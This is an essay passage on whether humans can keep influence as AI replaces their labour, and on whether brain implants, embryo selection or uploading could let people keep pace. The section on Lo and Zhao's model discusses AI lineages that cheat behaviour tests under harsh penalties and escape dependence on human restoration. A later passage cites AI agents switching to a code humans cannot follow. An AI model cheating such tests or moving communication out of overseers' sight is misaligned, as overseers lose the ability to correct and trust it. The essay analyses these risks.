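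A reader offered a more hopeful comparison in *Also very rough response*. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who was hostile to its privileges, because no royalist writer was nearly as witty. AI could make witty writing easy to produce. If groups friendly to humans paid for only 1% of the content, their content might still be about as entertaining as the other 99%, and people could choose the side they liked. This depends on people noticing whose side a story is on. In the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*, Duvenaud has since discussed why alignment itself may become unpopular.

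### The price of an hour's work

Wages are the likeliest place for the push to begin. Suppose an AI can do an hour of a person's work for $20, and its cost halves every year. An employer has no reason to pay a person more than the AI costs, so after *t* years the highest wage the person can get is

20 × 2<sup>−*t*</sup> dollars.

That is $10 after one year, $5 after two and $2.50 after three. If a person needs at least $2 an hour to live, the wage falls below subsistence after log<sub>2</sub>(20/2), or about 3.3, years. Slower progress only delays this. If the cost halved every three years, it would take about ten years.

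These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the AI's work is just as good, that customers don't care who does it, and that the cost keeps falling. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. If the cost stopped falling at $3, this person could still earn a poor living. Duvenaud expects AI to make most goods and services much cheaper at first, which would let people live on lower wages.

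Economists often reply with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. Suppose an hour of computer time can either earn $50 in drug research or do gardening that would take a person five hours. Using the computer for gardening then costs its owner $10 in lost research earnings for each hour of human work it replaces, so the owner should hire a human gardener at any wage below $10 an hour.

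This protects the gardener only while computing power is scarce. Companies will build more computers and use them for the most profitable research first. Once an extra hour of computer time earns only $5, the most the owner will pay a gardener falls to $1. Comparative advantage implies that hiring a person makes sense at some wage, but not that the wage will buy enough food.

*We Won't Be Missed* (2025), by the economist Pascual Restrepo, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. As computing power expands, companies automate all bottleneck work and may leave some supplementary work to people. Wages settle at the value of the computing power it would take to reproduce what a person does. People can still have jobs, and perhaps decent pay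 if computing power remains valuable, but labour's share of total income approaches zero.

Hiring people also has drawbacks besides their wages. Duvenaud compares future human workers with 12-year-olds, whom companies would not want even at a dollar an hour. He thinks people will regard using a human surgeon as reckless once machines are safer. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought mass unemployment could take quite a while, but expected people would eventually slow down any office or factory designed around AI. Some customers will always want a human priest, athlete or carer. But those customers need money, and if few people earn wages, that money will have to come from another source.

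Labour's share of income shows little sign of collapsing so far. Kulveit and colleagues put it near 60%. Employees' pay and benefits are only about half of US gross domestic income, but that measure leaves out what the self-employed earn. Both figures are still far from Restrepo's figure of zero.

Workers' pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If that share dropped from 60% to 10% while the economy grew tenfold, workers as a group would earn about two-thirds more than before. The income of capital owners would grow more than twentyfold, from 40% of the old economy to 90% of the new one. Whether people can subsist depends mostly on how much they earn, but their influence may depend more on their share, because they compete for political attention, land and the best lawyers against everyone else who has money.

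### Living off property or transfers

People who cannot earn wages could live on what they own. Davidson suggests that they could have AI invest for them, much as people now pay professional investors, and that this would fail only if the AI were badly misaligned. A defender of the paper replied that most people in the United States and Canada then had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with good advice. That obstacle may disappear when such companies sell shares to the public. A critic added in *Also very rough response* that the obstacle applies at least as strongly to AI systems, so it would favour well-connected humans over machines.

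Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it. Davidson asked why this should matter more than it does today, when all property already depends on the state. The answer was that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This seems right to me. A world of owners could be very rich, but one corrupt government or successful fraud could ruin people who had no way to earn the money back.

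Duvenaud compares future owners with the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats had land and political connections, and some did very well from coal and city land, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. He believes they ended up slightly poorer while the country became far richer. Kulveit prefers the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. The king once had a lot of say over tax revenue and could spend it. Officials still collect it in his name, but he no longer decides how to spend it.

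A reader objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and the American colonies fought a war. Later kings gave up their remaining power partly because they had seen what happened to those who resisted. To this reader, royal history looks more like a violent AI takeover followed by surrenders than like gradual disempowerment. The objection weakens the comparison, but a formal owner can still lose all control while keeping a title and a pleasant house.

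Those who own little would depend on transfers, such as a universal basic income. Duvenaud worries that if the only way to get richer is to persuade the government to give your group more, many people will become full-time activists, and governments may look for ways to limit their power. Someone would also have to decide who qualifies. Wiblin points out that large families would impose costs on everyone else, so the scheme would probably need limits on reproduction or on which new beings could claim transfers.

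Duvenaud thinks the most dangerous period could come much later, after the machine economy has grown so large that land or energy is scarce again. He gave 80,000 Hours the example of a family living comfortably on an acre. The same acre might support millions of virtual beings, and the rest of society might come to regard the family as "criminally decadent". The government could legally remove the family with a land tax that rose with the value of the acre, as property taxes already encourage some old people to leave large houses.

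Wiblin replied that the Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, so AI could set aside half of its surface for humans and give up only a tiny share of what it could have. Duvenaud compared humans to monkeys in a forest beside a growing city. A single government might decide to protect the forest, but if no one is in charge, whoever lives next to the last few trees has a strong reason to take them. He concluded that the only stable good outcomes involve strong global coordination, which might require something like a singleton. People have the most influence now, when they are bad at coordinating, and may have lost that influence by the time AI makes coordination easy.

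### Pensioners and oil states

Pensioners are the best evidence that people can stay protected when governments no longer need their labour. In rich countries, most pensioners live for years on money that other people earn, and politicians are usually afraid to upset them.

But pensioners have advantages that a whole unemployed species might not. They worked before they retired, so their pensions look earned. The people who pay for those pensions love their own parents. They also expect to grow old themselves, as do the judges and police who protect pensioners' houses. Pensioners also vote. If AI did nearly all the work, nobody paying to support humans would expect to become a human pensioner. A society could still keep its promises, especially if it designed its AI to care about keeping them, but sympathy and self-interest would help less.

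Rentier states, which Kulveit and colleagues discuss, are a more worrying comparison. These states get much of their money from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing their people's work. Equatorial Guinea became one of the richest countries in Africa per head after companies found oil there in the 1990s, but its ruling family kept much of the benefit and many people stayed poor. AI could give every government a similar source of income, and it could also replace the soldiers and clerks whom even an oil state needs.

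Oil does not always have this effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it put much of the revenue into a fund that belongs to the public. Qatar gives its citizens generous services but little political power, and it excludes the foreign workers who make up most of its population. These cases suggest that institutions matter most when they exist before the money arrives. They also show that people can be well provided for without having political influence, and that this provision can depend on who counts as a citizen.

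### When helping people pays

AI might also protect people because it needs them. Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat humans kindly because their existence depended on ours. Lo and Zhao (2026) turned this idea into a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They found that dependence can favour helpful behaviour, but only under fairly demanding conditions.

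The model follows lineages, which are families of AI systems that share infrastructure and weights (the numbers an AI learns in training). A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. In each generation, a copy can use all its resources to make more copies of itself, or use some of them to provide a service for people, such as public health. Lo and Zhao call the helpful behaviour "aligned", whatever the AI's aims. Selection then favours the lineages that make more copies.

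An AI lineage is not favoured just for helping humanity in general. If it makes people healthier and richer, they may support more AI, but that support benefits every lineage, including those that did nothing. The lineage that helped has used up resources, while its competitors get the same benefit without doing so.

The risk of a shared failure can make helping worthwhile for AIs. Copies in the same lineage can all break down together, for example because of a fault in their weights or a loss of power, and people then decide which ones to restore. If people prefer those that have been helpful, helping works like insurance: a small sacrifice in normal times gives a better chance of being restored after a disaster.

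In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, a lineage grows fastest over many cycles if it helps people half the time, because helping insures it against failures. Each cycle has a 5% chance of a failure, helping reduces a copy's growth by 10%, people restore only helpful copies, and no lineage can repair itself. A lineage that never helps doubles in every normal cycle but dies out at the first failure. One that helps half the time grows 1.9-fold in a normal cycle and loses half its copies in a failure. One that always helps loses nothing in a failure but grows only 1.8-fold in a normal cycle.

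More generally, if people offer restoration but no other rewards, selection favours helping with frequency

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*h*/(2*s* − 1),

where a result below 0 counts as 0 and one above 1 counts as 1. Here *p* is the chance of a failure in each cycle and *c* is the cost of helping. Accuracy, *s*, is the chance that people restore a helpful copy, and they restore an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*. The AI's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it, is *h*. The *p*/*c* term is the value of the insurance. The next term subtracts the help that people give to the wrong copies, and the last subtracts what the AI can do for itself.

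If *p* and *c* are again 5% and 10%, but people are 95% accurate and the AI has a tenth of their ability to restore it, then *f* is 0.50 − 0.05 − 0.11, or about 0.34. Selection then favours a lineage that helps people about a third of the time.

AI that helps people only some of the time may not keep them alive. In the model, helpful behaviour raises the growth of the human population and unhelpful behaviour lowers it. Both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant. Suppose, for illustration, that helping adds three units for every two that unhelpful behaviour takes away. If the effect of AI can grow without limit, people eventually need it to help more than 2/(3 + 2), or 40%, of the time. At 34%, their numbers decline towards zero, provided that AI can outgrow them without their help.

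The same equations give limits on how accurate people must be and how independent AI can become:

| Condition | For selection to favour any helping | For humans to survive |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy, if AI has a tenth of their ability to restore it | Above 79% | Above 99.6% |
| AI's ability to restore itself relative to people's, if they are 95% accurate | Below 42% | Below 4.5% |

In this example, people could die out even if they were accurate enough to produce an AI that is often useful. An observer who saw AI doing a lot of good might not notice how close the arrangement was to failing.

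Rewards in normal times could make a large difference. With 95% accuracy, if helping reduces a copy's growth by 10%, a bonus worth about 11% of its normal growth would make up for the loss. Selection would then favour helping all the time, even if the AI could repair itself. But people would have to keep providing a bonus of that size as the AI population grew. They could probably do this if they owned most of the computers, but could not if they lived on a small allowance from them.

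### How dependence could end

Selection can also weaken the conditions that made helping humans worthwhile for AIs. An AI lineage might put resources into repairing itself instead of serving people, and once self-repair protects it with fewer resources than helping does, selection eliminates helping. Even if the technology doesn't improve, a growing AI population may have to share a fixed amount of human help, so each copy gets less. In one version of Lo and Zhao's model, this alone is enough to end helpful behaviour and eventually humanity.

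Luck can matter too. When a larger human population can restore more AI, growth in human numbers encourages helping, which leads to further growth. Decline also reinforces itself. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures happened, and humans reached safety within ten generations in 52% of them. Early failures slowed the AI down and gave the human population time to grow.

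If the AI cannot restore itself at all, it cannot drive human numbers to zero, because its own numbers collapse when too few people are left to restore it. This is a reason to keep AI dependent on people for as long as possible, although people might still go through repeated population declines.

Humans can also control AI directly by refusing to run systems that behave badly. In the model, this works if the penalty is neither too weak nor too strong. When testers misjudge 10% of cases, even a helpful system risks a penalty, and if the penalty is very harsh, a system can do better by cheating the test. In one example, honest compliance is the best strategy only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a system's growth. The effect of control also does not last by itself. If helping reduces a system's growth by 5% per cycle and people stop favouring helpful AI, the ratio of always-helpful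 to unhelpful systems falls to about 8% of its earlier value after 50 cycles, or roughly one human generation.

People may lose the ability to exercise control because keeping it puts them at a disadvantage. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao suppose that staying independent of AI lowers people's reproductive success but saves them when AI fails. If independence lowers reproductive success by 30% and a serious failure happens in 6% of human generations, selection favours independence only 20% of the time. So the more reliable AI becomes, the less able people are to do without it. This resembles the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which nobody decides to give up power.

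Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of values and found that selection supplied enough help for humans in only 2.4% of them. Adding a 20% bonus for AI that people judge helpful raised the figure to 36.4%. Selection can also be slow. In three test cases, AI behaviour took between 12 and 45 human generations after control ended to come close to its long-run level. None of these numbers is a forecast, because Lo and Zhao chose the ranges for illustration and nobody knows how often AI lineages will suffer shared failures.

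In the model, humans inherit the habit of rewarding helpful AI, so those who make the effort can lose out to those who leave it to others. This assumption is probably too pessimistic about people. Governments already tax everyone to pay for food inspectors, and could pay for AI inspectors the same way, without people having to evolve the habit. But this requires governments that still work for their people, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt they will.

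The evidence makes it fairly likely that people who do nothing will lose influence once AI can replace nearly all their work, but it doesn't show that protection must fail. Public ownership, strong courts, accurate tests of AI behaviour and continued control over computers could all help. Material comfort looks easier to preserve than influence, because a small share of a huge economy could pay for a comfortable life but might buy very little power.

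### If protection fails

Even if protection failed, adaptation would not necessarily succeed. Duvenaud, Kulveit and Restrepo could be entirely right about unaltered humans, and altered humans could still lose their influence too.

The wage example shows how this could happen. Suppose an enhancement makes a person ten times as productive. Using AI to do an hour of that person's work would then cost $200. If that cost still halved every year, it would fall below $2 after about 6.6 years instead of 3.3, so the enhancement would delay that point by a little over three years. Enhancement would help more if people kept improving or could contribute something AI lacked, but the failure of protection gives no reason to think they could.

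Adapting might be harder once people are no longer needed for work. Brain implants and gene therapies will cost money, and people who have lost their wages may be unable to buy them. A government that no longer needs educated workers has little reason to pay to improve people's brains. Anyone who hopes to rely on adaptation if protection fails therefore has a reason to want protection to last long enough for people to pay for the changes.

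## Whether human abilities can grow fast enough

Nothing that existed in 2026 came close to the enhancement in the wage example, which made people ten times as productive. The best brain implants let paralysed people work a computer about as quickly as other people can with a mouse. Embryo selection might add a few points of IQ to children who will not grow up until the late 2040s, and nobody can copy a human brain. The one method that already makes large numbers of healthy people more productive is using AI as a tool, which changes neither the body nor the brain.

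How much people need to improve depends on what they want to do. Matching AI at its own work would take far more ability than understanding it well enough to overrule it. Enhancement looks close to hopeless for matching AI, but it might still help people understand AI well enough to overrule it.

### Brain implants

Neuralink's surgeons place a small device in the skull, and a robot inserts its flexible electrode threads into the brain. Software learns which patterns of brain activity match which intended movements, then turns those patterns into commands for a cursor or a robotic arm. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026. By November it had more than 30, and US regulators had approved a pivotal trial, a late-stage study whose results could support an application to sell the implant, as Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.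 The participants have had serious conditions such as spinal cord injuries or ALS, which destroys the nerve cells that control movement.

In October 2026 Neuralink announced that one participant had controlled a cursor at 11.32 bits per second, a record for the field. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Choosing one square from a grid of 1,024 takes ten bits, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. On that grid, the record would mean slightly more than one correct choice per second.

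The signals from individual neurons drift and become noisier, so the software that decodes them starts to make mistakes and needs recalibrating. Antipov (2026), in *Рекорд мозга* ("Brain record"), describes how Neuralink trained an AI model on more than 50,000 hours of participants' recordings to find patterns that stay stable. Some decoders then worked for weeks instead of days, and some users needed about ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day. For someone who cannot move, this is a large improvement in daily life.

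A healthy person would gain too little from a brain implant to justify surgery. People without disabilities typically manage 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and the record with an implant is only about 13% above the top of that range.

Progress has also been much slower than Musk predicted. In 2024 he expected implants to reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps "a megabit" within five years (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*). Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* gives 3.7 bits per second as the best result in a 2017 Stanford study. An increase from 3.7 to 11.32 in nine years means the rate doubled about every five and a half years. At that pace, implants would reach 1,000 bits per second in the early 2060s. Two results from different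 tests are weak evidence of a trend, but even at five times that pace, implants would reach a megabit many years later than Musk suggested.

The hardware may improve faster than the results in people. Paradromics, another implant maker, measured more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. Live in the Future, a website that compares implants, lists this as a result in sheep. The figure indicates how much information the device can carry out of a brain, but not how much a person could deliberately send.

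Merge Labs, the company Altman co-founded, wants to use ultrasound instead of putting electrodes into brain tissue. Electrodes pick up activity only from nearby neurons, and the most aggressive implants go just a few millimetres deep, while ultrasound can pass through many centimetres of brain. Sumner Norman, a co-founder, told Core Memory that ultrasound can show details as small as a tenth of a millimetre. A cube of that size contains dozens of neurons, and ultrasound detects their activity only indirectly, so Merge hopes to make the signal much clearer by adding proteins to the neurons.

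Those proteins are the hardest part of the plan. Merge hasn't explained how it would get them into the brain, though Core Memory presumes it would use gene therapy. No existing gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and making enough for one adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. The first device might sit on the membrane around the brain, and an external version might follow one day. Alex Blania, another co-founder, said the work would probably take "many years".

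### A limit inside the head

Even with an implant that could read every neuron perfectly, a person would still have to decide what to say. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people think and act at about 10 bits per second, although their senses take in roughly a billion.

Their calculation for typing starts with an expert who types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable (a "u" nearly always follows a "q") that each character adds, on average, only about one bit that a reader could not have guessed. If every key were equally likely, each keystroke would carry five or six bits, because a keyboard has dozens of keys. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits per second. Experts slow down sharply when they have to type random letters.

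Slow fingers don't seem to explain the limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it from memory. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, and then took about as long to make the moves. If the hands were the bottleneck, studying the cube should have been much faster than solving it. A champion at memorising shuffled cards reached about 18 bits per second, and a champion at memorising binary digits reached about 5.

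The following rates come from several kinds of measurement, so small differences between them mean little.

| Activity | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Typing English | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Listening to English | 13 | Zheng and Meister |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 | Zheng and Meister |
| Speaking | 39 | Zheng and Meister |
| Using a mouse | 8 to 10 | Tesla North |
| Implant that decodes imagined handwriting | 1.5 | Zheng and Meister |
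| Best cursor implant in a person | 11.32 | Antipov |

According to *What Needs to be Known* (2025), speech carries about 39 bits per second if researchers count sounds but only about 13 if they count words. This difference in counting probably explains why speech looks three times as fast as listening, even though people understand one another.

Implants raise the same problem. *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, in Scientific American, describes a study in which two people with paralysis typed up to 22 words a minute. By Zheng and Meister's method, that is about 1.8 bits per second. Live in the Future gives 5.8 bits per second for typing with the same research group's implants. Neuralink's cursor record can't be compared directly with either figure, because it involved selecting random squares on a grid, which are less predictable than English letters.

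Zheng and Meister use their estimate to answer Musk's complaint that typing is too slow. They predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second through any implant, so he might as well use a telephone. They call his belief that typing holds him back the "Musk illusion". A person could have any of about a thousand different thoughts in the next second, and so feels as though they are all there at once, but the thoughts come one at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider lines of play one after another, though exploring many in parallel would give them a huge advantage.

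### How firm is the limit?

Zheng and Meister's own figures for reading and recognising objects reach 45 to 50 bits per second, so "about 10" is only a rough guide. If people could send information as fast as they read, an implant might make them four times as fast as an expert typist. That would be a valuable product, but the gain in speed would be small by the standards of computing.

A more serious objection is that the estimate covers only deliberate tasks. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks but said that unconscious ones like walking could show much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025)). Paradromics tried to put a number on this in *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*. If each of 14 groups of joints can be in any of ten positions, and each can change ten times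 a second, describing a person's posture takes

14 × log<sub>2</sub>(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second.

But this estimate treats every position as equally likely and independent of the others. A half-bent knee will probably be only slightly more or less bent a tenth of a second later, and it will move together with the hip. Zheng and Meister deliberately avoided counting every key on the keyboard in this way. Walking may well take more than 10 bits per second, but 465 is probably much too high.

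Paradromics also argues that doing a task is different from experiencing it. A person who says "left" to a robot that then throws a basketball has completed the task without experiencing the game. This difference is a good reason to build better implants for people with paralysis, but it has little bearing on whether implants could help people compete with AI. Paradromics concedes that slow minds seem to "upend" the hope of transcendence through brain-computer interfaces.

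Enhancement would have the most to offer if people think faster than they can express their thoughts. All the measurements involve a natural body and an ordinary task, so they can't rule out faster thought that an implant might tap. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts this but explains why reading more of the brain may not be enough. The brain prepares words that the person never says and starts movements that it then cancels. An implant could detect these, but they become the person's own statement only when the person recognises and approves them. Jiang expects better implants to bring large gains at first, by reducing errors and predicting what the user wants, and much smaller gains once forming and confirming an intention becomes the slow step.

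An implant could skip the confirmation and act on its best guess, which would let the person get more done but control less of it. Sending more information into the brain has limits too. Playing the piano depends on the pianist's own hands, muscles and hearing, so copying one pianist's brain activity into someone else would not transfer the skill. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up practice but leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas directly into memory.

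The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering" may be able to overcome the limit on conscious thought. He is guessing, since nobody knows why the limit exists, but the prediction that implants will make people hundreds of times faster is also a guess and has less evidence behind it.

AI faces no such limit. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a 2025 demonstration in which two AI voice agents began talking in English, confirmed that they were both machines, and switched to modem-like sounds that no human listener could follow. Even in English, a language model that writes 75 words a second produces about 375 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's method, and a company can run thousands of copies at once.

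### Selecting and editing genes

Genetic enhancement aims to produce people who are healthier or more intelligent from birth, without connecting them to a computer. In embryo selection, a clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation and reads the DNA of each from a few cells. Many thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly, and a computer adds up their estimated effects into a score for each embryo. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score.

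A short formula gives the expected benefit over choosing at random:

gain in IQ points ≈ 15 × √(*R*²/2) × *m*.

The standard deviation of IQ is 15, and *R*² is the share of the variation between people that the score explains. The formula halves *R*² because embryos with the same parents differ less than strangers do. The last factor, *m*, is how many standard deviations above the average the best embryo is expected to be, which is about 1.54 for ten embryos.

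If a polygenic score explains 10% of the variation in IQ, choosing the best of ten embryos gains about 5 points, which would move a child from the middle of the population to about the 64th percentile. Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, expected only about 2.5 points from the scores available then. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, looked further ahead and estimated 11.5 points for the best of ten and 18.8 for the best of a hundred. In the formula, these gains correspond to a score that explains half of all variation. Each additional embryo helps less, so choosing from ten times as many less than doubles the gain.

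A child born from a selected embryo still has to grow up. If a clinic implants an embryo in early 2027, the resulting person will turn 20 in late 2047. Five generations of selection could add up to a large change, but at 25 years each they would take until the middle of the next century. Researchers may one day shorten this by turning stem cells into eggs and sperm, which would let them complete several generations in the laboratory before anyone was born. They have already made working eggs from mouse stem cells. Even if they manage it safely in humans, the children will take as long to grow up as any others.

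Gene editing changes DNA directly instead of choosing among existing embryos. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison. He had targeted a single gene. Raising intelligence this way would require hundreds of edits in one embryo, each bringing only a tiny gain, without damaging anything else.

Adults could in principle have their own brains edited, which would avoid the 20-year wait. But doctors would have to deliver the edits to billions of neurons in an already developed brain, and many of the relevant genes may have most of their effect before birth or in childhood. The plan also needs a gene therapy that can spread throughout the brain, which does not yet exist and which Merge Labs needs too.

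Embryo selection is the most predictable of these technologies and could produce many unusually able people over a century. But it offers nothing to people already alive who are worried about the next ten years.

### Copying a brain

Mind uploading is the only proposal that might remove the biological limit on speed. If a computer could run a person's mind a thousand times faster than a brain does, 10 bits per second would become 10,000. The upload could also copy itself. (Whether the upload would be the same person is another question.)

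Researchers would first have to preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. Software would trace every neuron and connection through the images. Finally, researchers would have to turn this wiring diagram into a working simulation.

Brain mapping has advanced a great deal. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The next year, the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain containing about half a billion connections. A human brain is about 1.2 million times larger than that sample, so mapping a whole one would take about 20 doublings in capacity. If capacity doubled every year from 2025, researchers could attempt it in 2045, and if it doubled every two years,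 in 2065.

AI could speed up the tracing a lot, because it is well suited to recognising the same neuron across thousands of images. Simulation may be harder to speed up. Researchers have had the worm's wiring for 40 years and still struggle to reproduce all of its behaviour. A wiring diagram does not fully record how strong each connection is, how the brain's chemistry changes it, or how it changes with learning. Shiu and colleagues (2024) used the fly map to build a simplified model of the whole brain, which correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. This is an important result, but the model is still far from reproducing everything a fly does, let alone a person's memories.

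An upload would also compete with AI for computers. It would have to carry out everything a human brain does, including much that the job doesn't require, while engineers could redesign an AI from scratch to do the job with less computing power. Uploads might keep pace if they could improve themselves as freely as engineers improve AI, but they would probably have to change a great deal.

### How fast AI is improving

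In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of this acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

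An ability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. If the pace then doubles, so that the ability doubles every two months, it grows 64-fold in a year. These doubling times are only an illustration, and METR's estimate covers tasks with a clear goal. AI may be improving more slowly at work where a good result is hard to define exactly. Still, AI's doubling time is far shorter than the five or six years implants take to double their speed, or than a human generation.

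### Human and AI teams

People who work with AI don't need to match it as long as they add something to what it can do alone. Studies often don't measure this contribution because they compare people who use AI with people who don't. A large gain in that comparison shows that AI is useful, but a company deciding whether to keep its employees will want to know how employees using AI compare with the AI alone.

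Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, reviewed 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two working together. On average, teams did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two partners alone. Teams tended to outperform the better partner when it was the person and fall short of it when it was the AI. They also did relatively well at creating things like text and images, and badly at making decisions. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so nearly all of them used AI that is now obsolete. AI has since become the better partner at many more tasks, so if the pattern still holds, there are now more tasks where adding a person would make the results worse.

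Later studies point in a similar direction. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested 50 doctors on difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those who could not scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. The doctors apparently didn't know when to accept its advice. Training could improve that, but doctors who simply copied GPT-4's answers would only have matched its score.

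*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble in which one person with AI did about as well as two people without it. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to be more productive, but it also suggests that a company could get the same work from half as many people.

In chess, a person with a computer could for some years beat a computer alone, but that advantage disappeared within about two decades. In 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, because the amateurs were better at choosing which program to trust and which positions to study. As the programs improved, the advantage shrank until people had almost nothing useful to add. Correspondence players are still allowed to use computers, and their top-level games now nearly always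 end in draws. Chess has fixed rules and an exact goal, so a similar advantage may last longer in politics or business.

Science is an example of a job in which AI has sped up only some stages. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. AI can suggest experiments much faster than people can carry them out. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking.

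For now, scientists are still needed to run and check experiments. That would change if AI learned to do this work too, and in mathematics it largely has. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis is about the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

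The proof is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A mathematician who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release.

### When a person slows the team down

Suppose a task needs 10 minutes of a person's time and 1 minute of an AI's, one after the other, so the team takes 11 minutes. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the team takes 10.1 minutes, only 8% less. If the faster AI could do the whole task by itself, it would need 0.1 minutes, making it about a hundred times faster than the team.

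Speeding up the AI can never bring the team's time below 10 minutes. An enhancement that doubled the person's speed would cut the total to 5.1 minutes, a larger reduction than any further improvement to the AI could achieve. But the AI alone would still be 51 times as fast as the team, and the next tenfold improvement would make it about 500 times as fast. To keep the same share of the work, people would have to speed up as quickly as AI does.

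Having a person check an AI's work is worthwhile when it prevents losses larger than those the delay causes. Suppose the check catches a serious mistake in one task out of a hundred, and each mistake would cost $50,000. The check is then worth $500 on average. That easily justifies ten minutes of a doctor's time before an operation, but it might not justify a ten-minute delay during a cyberattack that spreads in seconds. If the AI improves until the check catches a mistake in only one task out of 10,000, the check is worth only $5 on average, and most companies would drop it.

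People can reduce the delay by checking fewer tasks. If a person spends 10 minutes checking one task in every hundred, checking adds an average of 0.1 minutes per task. This works well if the team can tell which tasks matter most, but if only the AI can tell, the person depends on it to point out its own mistakes.

Other decisions need people because what they want helps determine which answer is right, as when a town chooses between building a park and a car park. An AI might predict the residents' vote in a second, but a prediction would not give them any power over the decision. In cases like this, the delay is worth accepting even if the AI's prediction is nearly always correct. The town might still lose out to a rival that acts sooner by letting AI decide, so rules that require human decisions would have to apply to both towns.

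### Cyborg horses

Yudkowsky and Soares think the attempt to keep up with AI is doomed. If Anyone Builds It compares enhanced humans with "cyborg horses" built using the technology of 1908, when Ford introduced the Model T. A cyborg horse might one day run as fast as a racing car, but engineers would build fast cars long before then, even if work on the horses had started 20 years earlier. Car designers can choose whatever wheels and engine work best, without having to build on a horse's body.

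They add that screens already send information into the brain very efficiently, because human eyes are good at taking in words. To beat reading, an implant would have to connect with a person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists are far from knowing how the brain stores them. If scientists began to find out, AI researchers might use the half-understood results before biologists could complete the work. An implant that let someone control ten computers at once would also be little help against an AI that could control a million.

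The horse analogy is persuasive about speed and cost, but less so about influence, because humans, unlike horses, can own the technology they compete with and make laws about it. Yudkowsky and Soares still favour human enhancement, but to help solve alignment rather than to race AI.

AI could speed up human enhancement too. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) predicts that AI will accelerate the necessary bioengineering, neuroscience and device design, and AI has already made Neuralink's decoders more stable. But testing in people is harder to speed up. Suppose a new implant takes two years to design and eight to test. If AI made the design work ten times faster, the total would fall only from 10 years to 8.2. Better simulations might shorten the trials, but unless doctors trust a simulation of the brain, they have to wait five years to learn what an implant does to a brain over five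 years. AI developers can test a new model within hours or days, so AI would probably speed up their work more.

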